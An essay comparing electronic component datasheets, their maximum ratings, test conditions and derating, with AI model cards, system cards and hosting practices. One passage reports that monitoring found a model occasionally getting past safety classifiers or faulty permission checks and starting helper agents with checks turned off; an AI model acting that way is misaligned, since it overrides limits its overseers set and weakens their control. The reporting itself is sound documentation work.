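# Component datasheets as a model for AI specifications: maximum ratings, test conditions and derating

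## What a component datasheet states

A component datasheet is a manufacturer's document describing an electronic part such as a transistor, a capacitor or a logic chip. It states how much voltage, current and heat the part can stand, how the part performed in the manufacturer's tests, and the conditions of those tests. Companies that train AI models also publish documents with their products, and the datasheet is an obvious pattern for them because it is short and engineers have long used it to buy parts from people they never meet. How much of the pattern carries over depends on what a datasheet commits its publisher to, which is less than the word "rating" suggests.

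### One datasheet from top to bottom

The 2N3904 is a small, three-lead silicon transistor that several manufacturers have sold under the same type number. A small current into one lead, the base, controls a much larger current from the collector to the emitter, so a designer can use the part as an amplifier or a switch. *General Purpose Transistors* (2021), onsemi's datasheet for the 2N3904 and the closely related 2N3903, lists the maximum ratings in its first table.

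| Maximum rating | Value |
|---|---|
| Voltage, collector to emitter | 40 V |
| Voltage, collector to base | 60 V |
| Voltage, emitter to base | 6 V |
| Continuous collector current | 200 mA |
| Total power dissipation, surrounding air at 25 °C | 625 mW |
| Total power dissipation, case at 25 °C | 1.5 W |
| Junction temperature, in operation or storage | −55 to +150 °C |

Dissipation is the power that the transistor turns into heat, and the junction is the active region of the silicon where this heat arises. onsemi notes below the table that stresses beyond these values may damage the device, and that users who exceed any of them should not assume it still works.

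All the limits apply at once, so the transistor can't run steadily at its maximum voltage and maximum current together. Forty volts and 200 mA make 8 W, nearly thirteen times the power that the transistor can shed in air at 25 °C, and would soon destroy it. At 40 V the power limit allows about 15 mA of steady current, and at 200 mA it allows about 3 V.

The datasheet then gives thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the junction warms for each watt of heat. From junction to surrounding air it is 200 °C per watt. A transistor that dissipates 0.625 W therefore runs 125 degrees hotter than the air, and in air at 25 °C its junction reaches 150 °C. The power rating is thus the temperature limit converted into a quantity that a circuit designer can calculate. The 1.5 W rating follows in the same way from the lower resistance between junction and case, 83.3 °C per watt. In warmer air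 the permitted power falls by 5 mW per degree, which is derating in its simplest form. onsemi's *NPN General-Purpose Amplifier* (2024), a newer sheet for the same transistor, states that its ratings are based on a maximum junction temperature of 150 °C. It also states that the ratings apply only to steady operation, and that a designer who wants to run the part in short pulses should consult the company.

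The second page lists the characteristics, which are measured properties of the part. The manufacturer gives each one as a minimum, typical or maximum value under stated test conditions. The best known for a transistor is current gain, the ratio of collector current to base current. For the 2N3904, onsemi gives a minimum gain of 100 and a maximum of 300, with 10 mA flowing and 1 V across the transistor. One 2N3904 may therefore have three times the gain of another while both meet the specification, so the designer has to build a circuit that works with either.

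Many rows give only a minimum or only a maximum, with a dash in the other column to show that onsemi makes no commitment on that side. The gain at 100 mA, which varies considerably with the test conditions, has a minimum of 30 and no maximum. Leakage current when the transistor is off has only a maximum, 50 billionths of an ampere, because buyers don't object to less leakage.

The figure of 40 V appears in both tables. As a maximum rating, it is the highest voltage the user may apply between collector and emitter. As a characteristic, it is the minimum breakdown voltage. A transistor that meets its specification will not break down below 40 V when onsemi tests it with 1 mA of collector current and nothing connected to the base. This claim about the product makes the rating a reasonable requirement to place on the user.

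Three pages of graphs follow, sixteen in all, under headings that begin with the word "typical". One plots gain against current at three junction temperatures, −55, 25 and 125 °C. The graphs show which way a property moves and roughly how fast, but onsemi does not guarantee that any particular transistor will follow them, and it tells customers to check typical values in their own application. Some manufacturers also put typical figures in the table. Nexperia's *PMBT3906VS 40 V, 200 mA PNP/PNP switching transistor* lists a minimum gain of 100 at 10 mA, a typical value of 180 and a maximum of 300, so a part with a gain of 110 meets the specification even if the designer counted on 180.

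### Ratings, recommended conditions and characteristics

The 2021 and 2024 sheets for the 2N3904 have no table of recommended operating conditions, which most sheets for logic chips include. An earlier revision, issued under the company's former name, ON Semiconductor, had a footnote stating that maximum ratings concern stress only and imply nothing about operation above the recommended conditions. The later sheets omit that wording. Texas Instruments' *SN74LVC1G08B-Q1 Automotive Single 2–Input Positive-AND Gate* (2026) contains all the statements together. It covers a tiny logic chip whose output goes high only when both of its inputs are high. For the supply voltage, the absolute maximum ratings run from −0.5 to 6.5 V and the recommended operating conditions from 1.1 to 5.5 V. The characteristics include the delay between a change at the input and the change at the output, which is typically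 2 nanoseconds and at most 2.8 with a supply of about 5 V and a light load.

An absolute maximum rating is a stress limit, set by the manufacturer, beyond which a component may be damaged. It does not guarantee that the part works at the limit, and Texas Instruments says so in a footnote. At most, manufacturers promise that the part will survive. In a passage quoted in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, Philips told customers that a device taken to its limits and then returned to recommended conditions would still function and would have lost none of its useful life. According to the same article, no manufacturer guarantees performance at or beyond the maximum.

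Recommended operating conditions are the range within which the manufacturer stands by the performance figures. Nolan, Soltero and Rao (2002) explain in *Understanding and Interpreting Standard-Logic Data Sheets*, a Texas Instruments guide, that the values in this table serve as the test conditions for the characteristics. Philips likewise told its customers to treat the table as the conditions under which it tested the devices, not as a set of guaranteed limits. Through the two tables together, the manufacturer therefore promises that the delay will not exceed the stated maximum if the supply, the temperature and the load stay inside the stated conditions. Without those conditions, the 2.8 nanoseconds would mean very little, because the same chip may take 48.4 nanoseconds at a supply of about 1.2 V, which is also inside the recommended range.

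If a datasheet has no table of recommended conditions, the reader has only the test conditions beside each figure to judge when that figure applies. In its 2024 datasheet for the 2N3904 transistor, onsemi says that the characteristics apply under the listed test conditions and that performance may differ under others.

At 6 V, the logic chip is half a volt above its recommended range and half a volt below its maximum. Texas Instruments says that brief operation at that voltage may do no damage, but the chip may not be fully functional, and running it this way may affect its reliability and shorten its life. Nolan and colleagues write that customers often ask the company for an assurance that a chip will work outside its specified conditions. They answer that the chip may perform flawlessly in the customer's circuit, but the company does not claim that it will be as reliable or perform as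 well.

Manufacturers disagree about what happens to a part used between its recommended range and its maximum ratings. Some of those in the Electronics Cooling article held that such use does not affect the part's useful life, though its performance is no longer certain. Motorola, in a 1998 email to one of the article's contributors, raised concerns about useful life if such use was prolonged. Identical numbers on two datasheets may therefore have different meanings, and the buyer has to ask the manufacturers what they intend.

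A chip can leave its recommended range without moving toward damage. At 0.8 V, the logic chip is below its recommended minimum of 1.1 V but nowhere near a harmful stress, and Texas Instruments specifies nothing at that voltage. Above 6.5 V, the chip may be permanently damaged. Analog Devices' *Observing Maximum Ratings or How to Avoid Forecasts of Doom* says manufacturers never commit themselves on how far above such a limit damage begins.

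### Who answers for the limit

The accepted meaning of "absolute maximum" comes from IEC 60134, *Rating systems for electronic tubes and valves and analogous semiconductor devices* (1961), a nine-page standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets international standards for electrical technology. Fourteen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, voted explicitly for its publication, and it is still in force. The IEC describes its purpose as a better understanding of rating systems, "especially in the division of responsibility between the manufacturer and the circuit designer."

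Under the definition, absolute maximum ratings are "limiting values of operating and environmental conditions" that apply to any device of a given type, and that users should not exceed even in the worst conditions. The device manufacturer chooses the values to give "acceptable serviceability", but takes no responsibility for variations in the equipment around the device or for the effects of differences between devices. The equipment manufacturer should design so that, "initially and throughout life", no device exceeds any limit under the "worst probable operating conditions". The design should account for variations in the supply voltage, other components, control settings, load, signal, environment, and the characteristics of the device itself and of every other device in the equipment.

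The word "probable" in that phrase means that a designer has to allow for high mains voltage on a hot day with an ageing capacitor in the circuit, but not for every imaginable fault.

The same IEC standard also divides the work in other ways. Mullard (1960), a British maker of valves (the vacuum tubes that transistors later replaced), defined three rating systems based on definitions the IEC had agreed. The systems differ in how much variation the manufacturer has already allowed for. Two of them refer to a "bogey" valve, one whose characteristics match the published nominal values.

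| Rating system | Variation the manufacturer answers for | What the equipment designer must keep within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design-centre | Normal variation in supply, components, controls, load, signal, environment and all the valves | A bogey valve, when new, at the normal supply voltage |
| Design-maximum | Variation in the valve itself | A bogey valve, throughout life, under the worst probable conditions |
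| Absolute maximum | None | Any valve, throughout life, under the worst probable conditions |

Unless it stated otherwise, Mullard used the design-centre system, which is the easiest for the designer. Equipment that passed the check at its nominal voltage could run from a mains supply that varied by ten per cent, because Mullard's ratings already allowed for that variation. Under the absolute maximum system, the designer has to make the allowance. If a 2N3904, which has a 40 V limit, runs on a supply that may rise ten per cent above its nominal voltage, that nominal voltage has to be about 36 V or less, since even 38 V would rise to 41.8 V. A limit is therefore incomplete until the reader knows which rating system it uses, because a 40 V limit that already allows for supply variation permits a higher nominal voltage than one that does not.

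Transistor makers settled on the rating system that leaves the most responsibility to the designer. Philips Semiconductors' *NPN switching transistor 2N3904* (1999) has a line above its limiting values placing them under the IEC's absolute maximum system, and Nexperia uses the same line. Microchip, which makes microcontrollers and other chips, states this responsibility as a requirement that the system integrator "shall design the system" so that nothing exceeds the absolute maximum ratings.

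The standard does not specify how a manufacturer arrives at the number. Philips' 2N3904 has the same maximum ratings of 40 V and 200 mA as onsemi's, and the same maximum junction temperature, but Philips allows only 500 mW of power where onsemi allows 625 mW. The difference comes from thermal resistance, which Philips gives as 250 degrees per watt for a transistor mounted on a circuit board of a named material, and onsemi gives as 200. Neither company is wrong, but the type number does not determine the limits, so an engineer who swaps one maker's part for the other's has to read the new datasheet.

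### The same division for an AI model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The model's context is everything it receives when it produces an output: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of tools such as a web search.

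The developer trains and supplies the model. The deployer builds it into a product or uses it in its own work, and one company can be both. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or its partners control, and the deployer sends it requests over the internet. The deployer of a downloadable model obtains the weights and runs them wherever it likes.

In the terms of IEC 60134, the AI developer corresponds to the component manufacturer and the deployer to the equipment designer. A model datasheet, the AI counterpart of a component datasheet, would have to state which variation the developer has allowed for and which it leaves to the deployer. This variation is harder to specify for a model than for a transistor, where it comes down to voltages, currents and temperatures that an engineer can measure and compare with limits. A model's context is a body of text, images or other data,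 and there is no agreed scale for ranking contexts.

A limit is enforceable if someone can prevent a breach, or can detect it afterwards and penalize whoever is responsible. It is advisory if it depends on the reader's willingness to follow it. onsemi cannot prevent anyone from connecting a 2N3904 to 50 V, and would not know if someone did. The equipment designer can prevent it with a regulator that limits the voltage, whether or not the equipment's owner has ever seen a datasheet. If the designer neglects this, the part often fails.

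An AI model seldom fails as visibly as an overloaded component. In a context far from anything its developer tested, it will often go on producing fluent text, and a bad answer harms whoever relies on it. The developer of a hosted model can refuse requests, because they pass through computers it controls. The developer of a downloadable model has no such control, like onsemi after a sale, and whoever downloads the model can also copy and alter it. A limit that nobody can enforce is only advice, even if the datasheet lists it as a maximum. So for every limit, somebody has to ask whether the developer, the deployer or a public authority could enforce it, and whether any of them would notice a breach.

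## What existing AI documents already state

People have been adapting the component datasheet to AI since at least 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), a working draft based on electronics datasheets, proposed that every public dataset, commercial API and pretrained model come with a document of three to five pages. A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. An API lets customers send requests to a hosted model, and a pretrained model is one that somebody has already trained and others can reuse.

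They wrote that most such products came with no detailed account of recommended uses or of the tests behind them. For example, commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph were almost perfect for light-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33 per cent for darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. Similarly, a figure for a transistor's gain means little without the current at which the manufacturer measured it.

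The draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" includes a sample datasheet for an aluminium capacitor, with its operating temperature range, tolerance, a dimensioned drawing, and graphs of how its properties change with time, temperature and frequency. Gebru and colleagues also noted that such datasheets give absolute maximum voltages and carry disclaimers about use in nuclear power plants and life support. Their questions for dataset creators cover why the dataset exists, what is in it, who collected it and how, who maintains it, and what legal and ethical duties apply. None asks for a limit that the user must never exceed. One question about recommended evaluation measures comes close to asking for test conditions, and several about errata, updates and obsolescence cover the kind of information found in a manufacturer's change notice.

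The earlier draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues only outlines a datasheet for models. Such a datasheet would describe a pretrained model's training data and tested behaviour, but the draft leaves open which behaviour matters and how to measure and report it. Gebru and colleagues asked the institutions that produce models to work out a "datasheet for models" with their customers. The version published in Communications of the ACM in 2021 still starts from electronics datasheets, but it proposes datasheets only for datasets.

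### Why datasheets spread in hardware

Gebru and colleagues gave four reasons why datasheets had become universal in hardware, and the reasons carry over to AI unevenly.

A buyer needs to know far more than a component's headline figure, such as its resistance, to judge where the part will work. This is at least as true of AI, where a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) may be a very poor guide to its behaviour in a different setting.

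Manufacturers also publish datasheets to limit their liability. If a part fails and injures someone, the seller may have to pay unless it had clearly placed that use outside the part's operating characteristics. Gebru and colleagues doubted that this incentive would work as well for AI, where failures are harder to see and to trace back to a dataset. They also warned that extra detail could expose an organization to legal and public relations risks, which gives it a reason to write less. California and the EU now require some developers to document their systems, so the decision to do so no longer depends on self-interest alone.

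Of these reasons, market pressure has carried over least to AI. They wrote that a hardware builder would never buy a component without a datasheet, but people do download AI models without basic information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. For about 27 per cent of them, a standard tool found no licence, which tells users what they may legally do with a model. Some of the difference may be because a download is free and a developer can try the model the same day.

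A datasheet helps engineers understand how a part behaves outside its specification. Manufacturers test different kinds of component differently, but nearly every datasheet includes the same minimum set of tests. AI has no such minimum, although standards for reporting evaluations have begun to appear. Gebru and colleagues pointed out that even datasets of the same type need different specifications for different uses, since a face dataset for a worldwide product has to include people from around the world.

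### Model cards and what followed

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended use, performance and limitations. It reports performance across domains to help prevent unsuitable uses (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, *TechOps*, 2025). IBM researchers proposed FactSheets, also in 2019, and added information on provenance, safety and security. They modelled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a company declares that its product meets a stated requirement. How informative the declaration is depends on that requirement.

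Both templates have the same weakness as a basis for a model datasheet. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko et al., 2025) observes that the templates tell developers what to document but give little guidance on how to measure it. Two developers can therefore fill in the "performance" field with figures that readers cannot compare.

Windmann and colleagues designed a card that includes test measurements for models that process industrial sensor readings. The person filling in the card first defines an operational design domain, an explicit description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, for example by setting an acceptable range for each sensor. That person then runs the model through realistic disturbances of increasing severity, such as sensor faults, and plots how performance falls. Windmann and colleagues tried the card on a model that forecasts penicillin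 concentration in a simulated fermentation tank. The sensor ranges serve the same purpose as recommended operating conditions, and the plots resemble the graphs at the back of a transistor datasheet. The method depends on numerical inputs, and a model that reads contracts or emails has no sensor ranges to record.

The closest match in name is *IG1232 AI Model Data Sheet Specification v1.0.0* from TM Forum, an industry association for telecommunications companies. It is meant to let potential users decide whether a model suits a task and, if so, how to deploy it safely and effectively. It sets minimum standards for information on provenance, performance metrics, limitations and restrictions, and defines the datasheet as a JSON schema, a template that a computer can read and check.

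The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers details such as the model's name, release date, size, input and output types, intended uses and training data. Some entries are for companies that build on the model, and others are for the authorities, who receive them only on request. Lucaj and colleagues describe a separate European Commission template for general-purpose models, which covers the sources of training data.

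Lucaj and colleagues also wrote their own templates for data, models and applications. The team that trains the model records its training settings and test results. The team that builds the application records its intended use, its limitations and how people interact with it. This resembles the division in IEC 60134, where the equipment designer is responsible for the conditions around the part. Someone who reads only the model template may therefore learn how the model scored but not the limits on its use. Lucaj and colleagues recommend that each version of a document stay unchanged once issued, so that anyone can later reconstruct what it contained.

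OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Despite its name, it functions differently from a component specification because it states aims that a model can fall short of. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar role. Developers publish measurements of how far a model meets such aims in system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that accompany new models.

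### A system card read as a datasheet

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. The two are one model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and blocks fewer of these tasks. The table compares the card with the elements of a component datasheet. "No section" means that the contents list, where a buyer would look first, has no heading for the item, though the card may mention it elsewhere.

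| Datasheet element | What the card contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and revision | Model names, card date, knowledge cutoff of June 2026; tests use "the final snapshots" unless otherwise specified | Present |
| Maximum limits | A link to the Usage Policy, which "details prohibited uses of our models"; a description of blocked tasks | In a separate policy; no section of limits |
| Operating conditions | "Output quality varies by language"; "Claude outputs text only" | Scattered; no section |
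| Test conditions | "Each section states which configuration of the model it evaluated" | Present, test by test |
| Guaranteed against typical values | Observed results, such as "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | No section of guaranteed values |
| Derating guidance | "a wider safety margin" in Anthropic's own blocking of cybersecurity requests | No section for deployers |
| Change notice | Comparisons with earlier models | No change log |

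Identity is the best-covered element, but the descriptions of Mythos 5.1 differ. Anthropic describes it in the summary as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, and in the section on evaluations as a model "which has no safeguards". A vetted customer whose version has some safeguards would need to know which description fits the configuration behind a given result. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards at all, for example when it measured how well the model could run an influence campaign.

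Results also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat service, because the system prompt there includes safety instructions. A deployer who writes a different system prompt can't assume the model will do as well.

The card has no close equivalent of an absolute maximum rating, and the limits it mentions differ in who can enforce them. The Usage Policy tells customers what they may not do. Fable 5.1 also uses classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block some of them, so Anthropic, unlike onsemi, can enforce those limits itself. These blocks protect other people from what a user might do with the model, whereas a voltage rating protects the component from its user.

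Anthropic also has thresholds that govern its own conduct. It judges that Mythos 5.1 meets the lower one, because the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges that the model doesn't meet the upper one, because it can't yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. A reader can't check the upper threshold by comparing a measured value with a printed limit, as they could for a transistor. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raised this problem about the next version's card. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the upper threshold, but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have triggered it.

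Anthropic gives no guaranteed values for a more basic reason than caution. In a transistor datasheet, the minimum and maximum cover differences between individual parts, and the manufacturer can reject parts that fall outside them. An AI developer can't do the same with copies of a model, because they all have the same weights. A model's results vary mainly with context, and the developer can test only some contexts. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it occasionally found the model getting past safety classifiers or faulty permission checks and, more rarely still, starting helper agents with those checks turned off. The rate of under 0.01 per cent refers to these cases. It may be higher or lower for a deployer with other tasks and permissions, so a datasheet would list the figure as "typical".

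OpenAI makes the same reservation about its own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded its account of the tests' limitations to note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

On derating, the card describes the developer's safety margin but does not tell deployers how to set their own. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cybersecurity than its predecessor, Anthropic set the classifiers to block some harmless and borderline requests as well as dangerous ones. The summary gives no figure for the size of this margin, which does not help a deployer concerned about wrong answers in other work, such as bookkeeping.

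Some of the missing operating advice exists in other documents. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers who build on the newer model, covers how much effort to have the model spend on a request, what to do when it stops before finishing, how to handle approvals, and what to do with instructions written for earlier models. Electronics companies publish similar guidance as application notes. The guide also warns that Fable 5.2 behaves differently from its predecessors in a few ways, so a deployer who switches versions needs to reread the documentation, as an engineer does after changing transistor suppliers.

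Some system cards now include change logs, though the one for Fable 5.1 does not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, opens with a list of corrections made two days later. One changes "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Another changes the effort setting at which the model did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Both look like clerical errors, but a reader who missed the corrections would have attributed results to the wrong model or the wrong test setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log, listed at the top of its contents. The entries in the Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra logs mostly record changes to the document. Deployers also need notice of changes to the model and its safeguards, since either can alter a working product.

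Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the new card's opening section, on training, and those of earlier cards. The main sections on risk, cybersecurity, safeguards, agents and alignment also come in the same order, so readers can repeat the comparison on the newer card starting from the same headings.

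### Missing information and missed information

System cards cover a small number of models from a few large companies. The Hugging Face study is the best measurement of documentation for the far larger number of models that anyone can download. Erfan and colleagues started with 2,942,466 public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent of the total. More than four-fifths of the models they kept generate text.

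Erfan and colleagues then ran a tool from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The tool collects the information it finds about a model on Hugging Face, including the text of its model card, and arranges it as an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the model and what went into it. They counted how many of these inventories contained each item.

| Item | Models | Share |
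|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 211 | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0.00% |

The tool also scores each inventory out of 100 for completeness. The mean score was 54.31, and no model scored below 46.6. These scores make the documentation look better than it is, because 20 points are for required items, such as the inventory's format and serial number, that the tool supplies itself.

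The zero for intended use can't reflect what developers wrote, because the highest-scoring inventories include versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose model card has a section headed "Intended Use". Six other model-card items are also at exactly zero, including ethical considerations and evaluation metrics, even though Erfan and colleagues collected evaluation metrics directly from Hugging Face at the start of the study. So many exact zeros across nearly 98,000 models suggest that the tool did not search for these items, or searched in the wrong place. Almost every inventory has a description, and almost all of the descriptions are placeholders, which looks more like a software default than a choice that so many people made separately.

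Erfan and colleagues manually compared their records for 100 inventories with the tool's score reports. This confirmed that they had copied the scores correctly, but it could not reveal statements in a model card that the tool had overlooked. They acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which items appear.

The 16.74 per cent figure for limitations is more credible, because the tool evidently can find them. It found limitations for 49.04 per cent of the models that had both a research paper and a declared dataset, and for only 7.16 per cent of those with neither. The same tool processed both groups, so much of that gap probably comes from differences in what people wrote, unless the better-documented models also use headings that the tool recognizes more easily. The true share of models with stated limitations may well be higher than 16.74 per cent. Checking this would require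 reading a sample of the model cards and comparing them with the tool's output.

A better form would remove some of this uncertainty. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues filled in two trial datasheets, one for a collection of face photographs and one for a collection of text. They marked unknown information in red, for much the same purpose as the dashes in onsemi's tables. A model datasheet could require an entry for every limit and accept "not tested" or "no limit set" as answers. Readers would then know whether the author had considered each limit. With a JSON schema like TM Forum's, a program could reject any datasheet with a blank entry, though it could not check whether the answers were true.

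## Naming the tested model and its test conditions

In onsemi's table of characteristics, the 2N3904 transistor's minimum current gain with 1 V across the part is 100 at 10 mA, but only 30 at 100 mA and 40 at 0.1 mA. If a designer copies the 100 without its test current and uses it to design a circuit that switches 100 mA, the circuit will supply 1 mA to the base, but a transistor that only just meets its specification will need more than 3 mA.

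According to a footnote to the same table, onsemi measures the gain in pulses of at most 300 microseconds, with the current on for at most 2 per cent of the time. This is probably to limit heating, because gain changes with temperature. A steady 100 mA at 1 V is 0.1 W, which would warm the junction by about 20 degrees, while the pulses warm it by less than half a degree on average. An engineer who measured the same transistor with a steady current could therefore get a different gain from onsemi's, even if both measured correctly.

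Reports of AI benchmark scores often give only a model's name and a percentage. To make such a score usable, a model datasheet has to identify the model more precisely than by name and list the test conditions.

### Naming the part

A model's output depends on its weights and on several choices people make after training. Any of these choices can change the output while the product name stays the same.

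| What to fix | Meaning | Who usually controls it in a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version of the trained numbers | Developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Deployer, though the host may add text |
| Sampling settings | Rules for choosing among likely next words, such as "temperature", which sets how much chance enters the choice | Deployer, within the host's limits |
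| Reasoning effort | How much working the model does before it answers | Deployer, or a default in the product |
| Tools | Web search, a code interpreter and so on | Deployer |
| Safety filters | Programs that block some requests or answers | Developer or host |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the computer uses for each number; fewer bits save money and lose accuracy | Host |
| Host | The company that runs the model, with its hardware and software | Deployer chooses the host, and the host chooses the rest |

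*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) defines what is measured when testing a hosted model as a "service object" with eight elements, including the model variant, the provider, the length of text the service accepts and the time of measurement. Time is included because a host can change the other elements from one week to the next. Li and colleagues also separate three levels of identity that public catalogues tend to merge: a family of models, a named variant within it, and the exact released weights. A datasheet figure should refer to the exact weights, since models in the same family can behave differently.

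Weights that anyone can download are easy to name because each revision of the files can have its own identifier. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports tests of the downloadable model Kimi K2 and gives the model's full name, its revision identifier and the version of vLLM, the program that ran it. Another engineer could set up the same test from these details.

They also show why the weights alone are not enough. The engineer was testing tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to have another program do something. The model made 1,286 tool calls in one test on the service run by Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, and all of them had a valid format. The engineer's first attempt with vLLM went so badly that he called it "broken".

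A customer of a hosted model never sees the model's files and has to rely on the host to identify the version. The host can help by giving each version a dated name and keeping that version unchanged, so that new weights always get a new name.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Component makers sometimes change a product but keep its type number, and they tell customers through a product change notice. In April 2003 Texas Instruments issued one for the UC2950 chip, whose maximum supply current rose from 30 to 36 mA after production moved to another factory. According to the notice, which Electronics Cooling quotes, a reference diode from the new factory had a higher breakdown voltage, which raised the currents that depended on it. A customer whose circuit could spare only 32 mA had to redesign it, although the chip's name and function were unchanged.

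A notice for a model would also need to give the old figure, the new figure, the date and the cause. Anthropic had to work these out afterwards when three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse from August to early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that one fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and 16 per cent at the peak on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Claude, the peak was 0.18 per cent, so a customer's exposure depended on where it bought the model.

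Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the remaining fault, some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which next word was most likely. The most likely word was sometimes excluded altogether, and the same request might work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic's own benchmarks didn't detect these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, the company's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), gave customers dates and affected models for two of the faults. Texas Instruments could write its notice because it had moved the production itself and measured the result. A provider can't give notice of a fault it hasn't found, so a deployer that depends on a model needs to repeat a small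 set of its own tests at intervals.

Deliberate changes are easier to announce than accidental ones. In spring 2026 Anthropic traced another series of complaints to Claude Code, its programming agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools). *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change. From 26 March, a bug made the program discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. It removed the line four days later.

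None of these changes affected the API, so the service stayed the same throughout those weeks for people who sent requests straight to Claude Opus 4.6, but it changed for programmers who used the model inside Claude Code. Neither group would have learned of the changes from a notice that covered only the weights. Whoever controls a layer has to give notice of changes to it, so for many products the developer, the host and the deployer each have to give notice.

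### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer lets anyone download a model, many companies can sell access to it under the same name. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, compared hosts of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b. It ran the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 32 times on each host with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a median score of 93.3 per cent on most hosts, 80 per cent on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent on CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

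Azure scored low because its software was out of date and ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft fixed this within days, and the score rose to 93.3 per cent. Until then, customers who asked for high effort had been getting medium, and they could not have told this from the answers.

The gaps remained the following year. *Token Arena* (2026) reports that scores for the same model, offered by 19 services, differed by up to 9.5 points on the same competition and up to 4.8 points on a broader measure of quality. Some of that spread is chance, because 19 noisy scores would differ even if the services were identical.

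The research group Epoch AI ran several downloadable models on different hosts to find out why their scores differed. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. Some refused requests because of heavy traffic, and Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer after repeated failures, which it does not normally do. One host never received the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. Hosts also did noticeably worse with a recently released model than with an established one. Most of these are service failures that a host could correct without changing the model's weights.

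Buyers can now check very cheaply for the crudest problem, a different model sold under the advertised name. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also repeats a few unusual ones that help identify it. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model among 94 on record 92.5 per cent of the time.

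Parikh then spent $7.20 testing 96 services that offered 13 downloadable models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Ninety-two services matched the model they advertised. One sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick; when asked, its replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma 4's. (Hosts charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.) Another behaved like the advertised model with reasoning turned off. Parikh could not reach a conclusion about the remaining two, one of which is run by the model's own developer, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but does not prove fraud.

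A match shows only that the advertised model is the closest of the 94, so the service may still be running it at lower precision or with a different setting. Eighteen of the matching services differed measurably from other hosts of the same model. Of 15 services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason on nearly every request, three on none, and one on 38 per cent.

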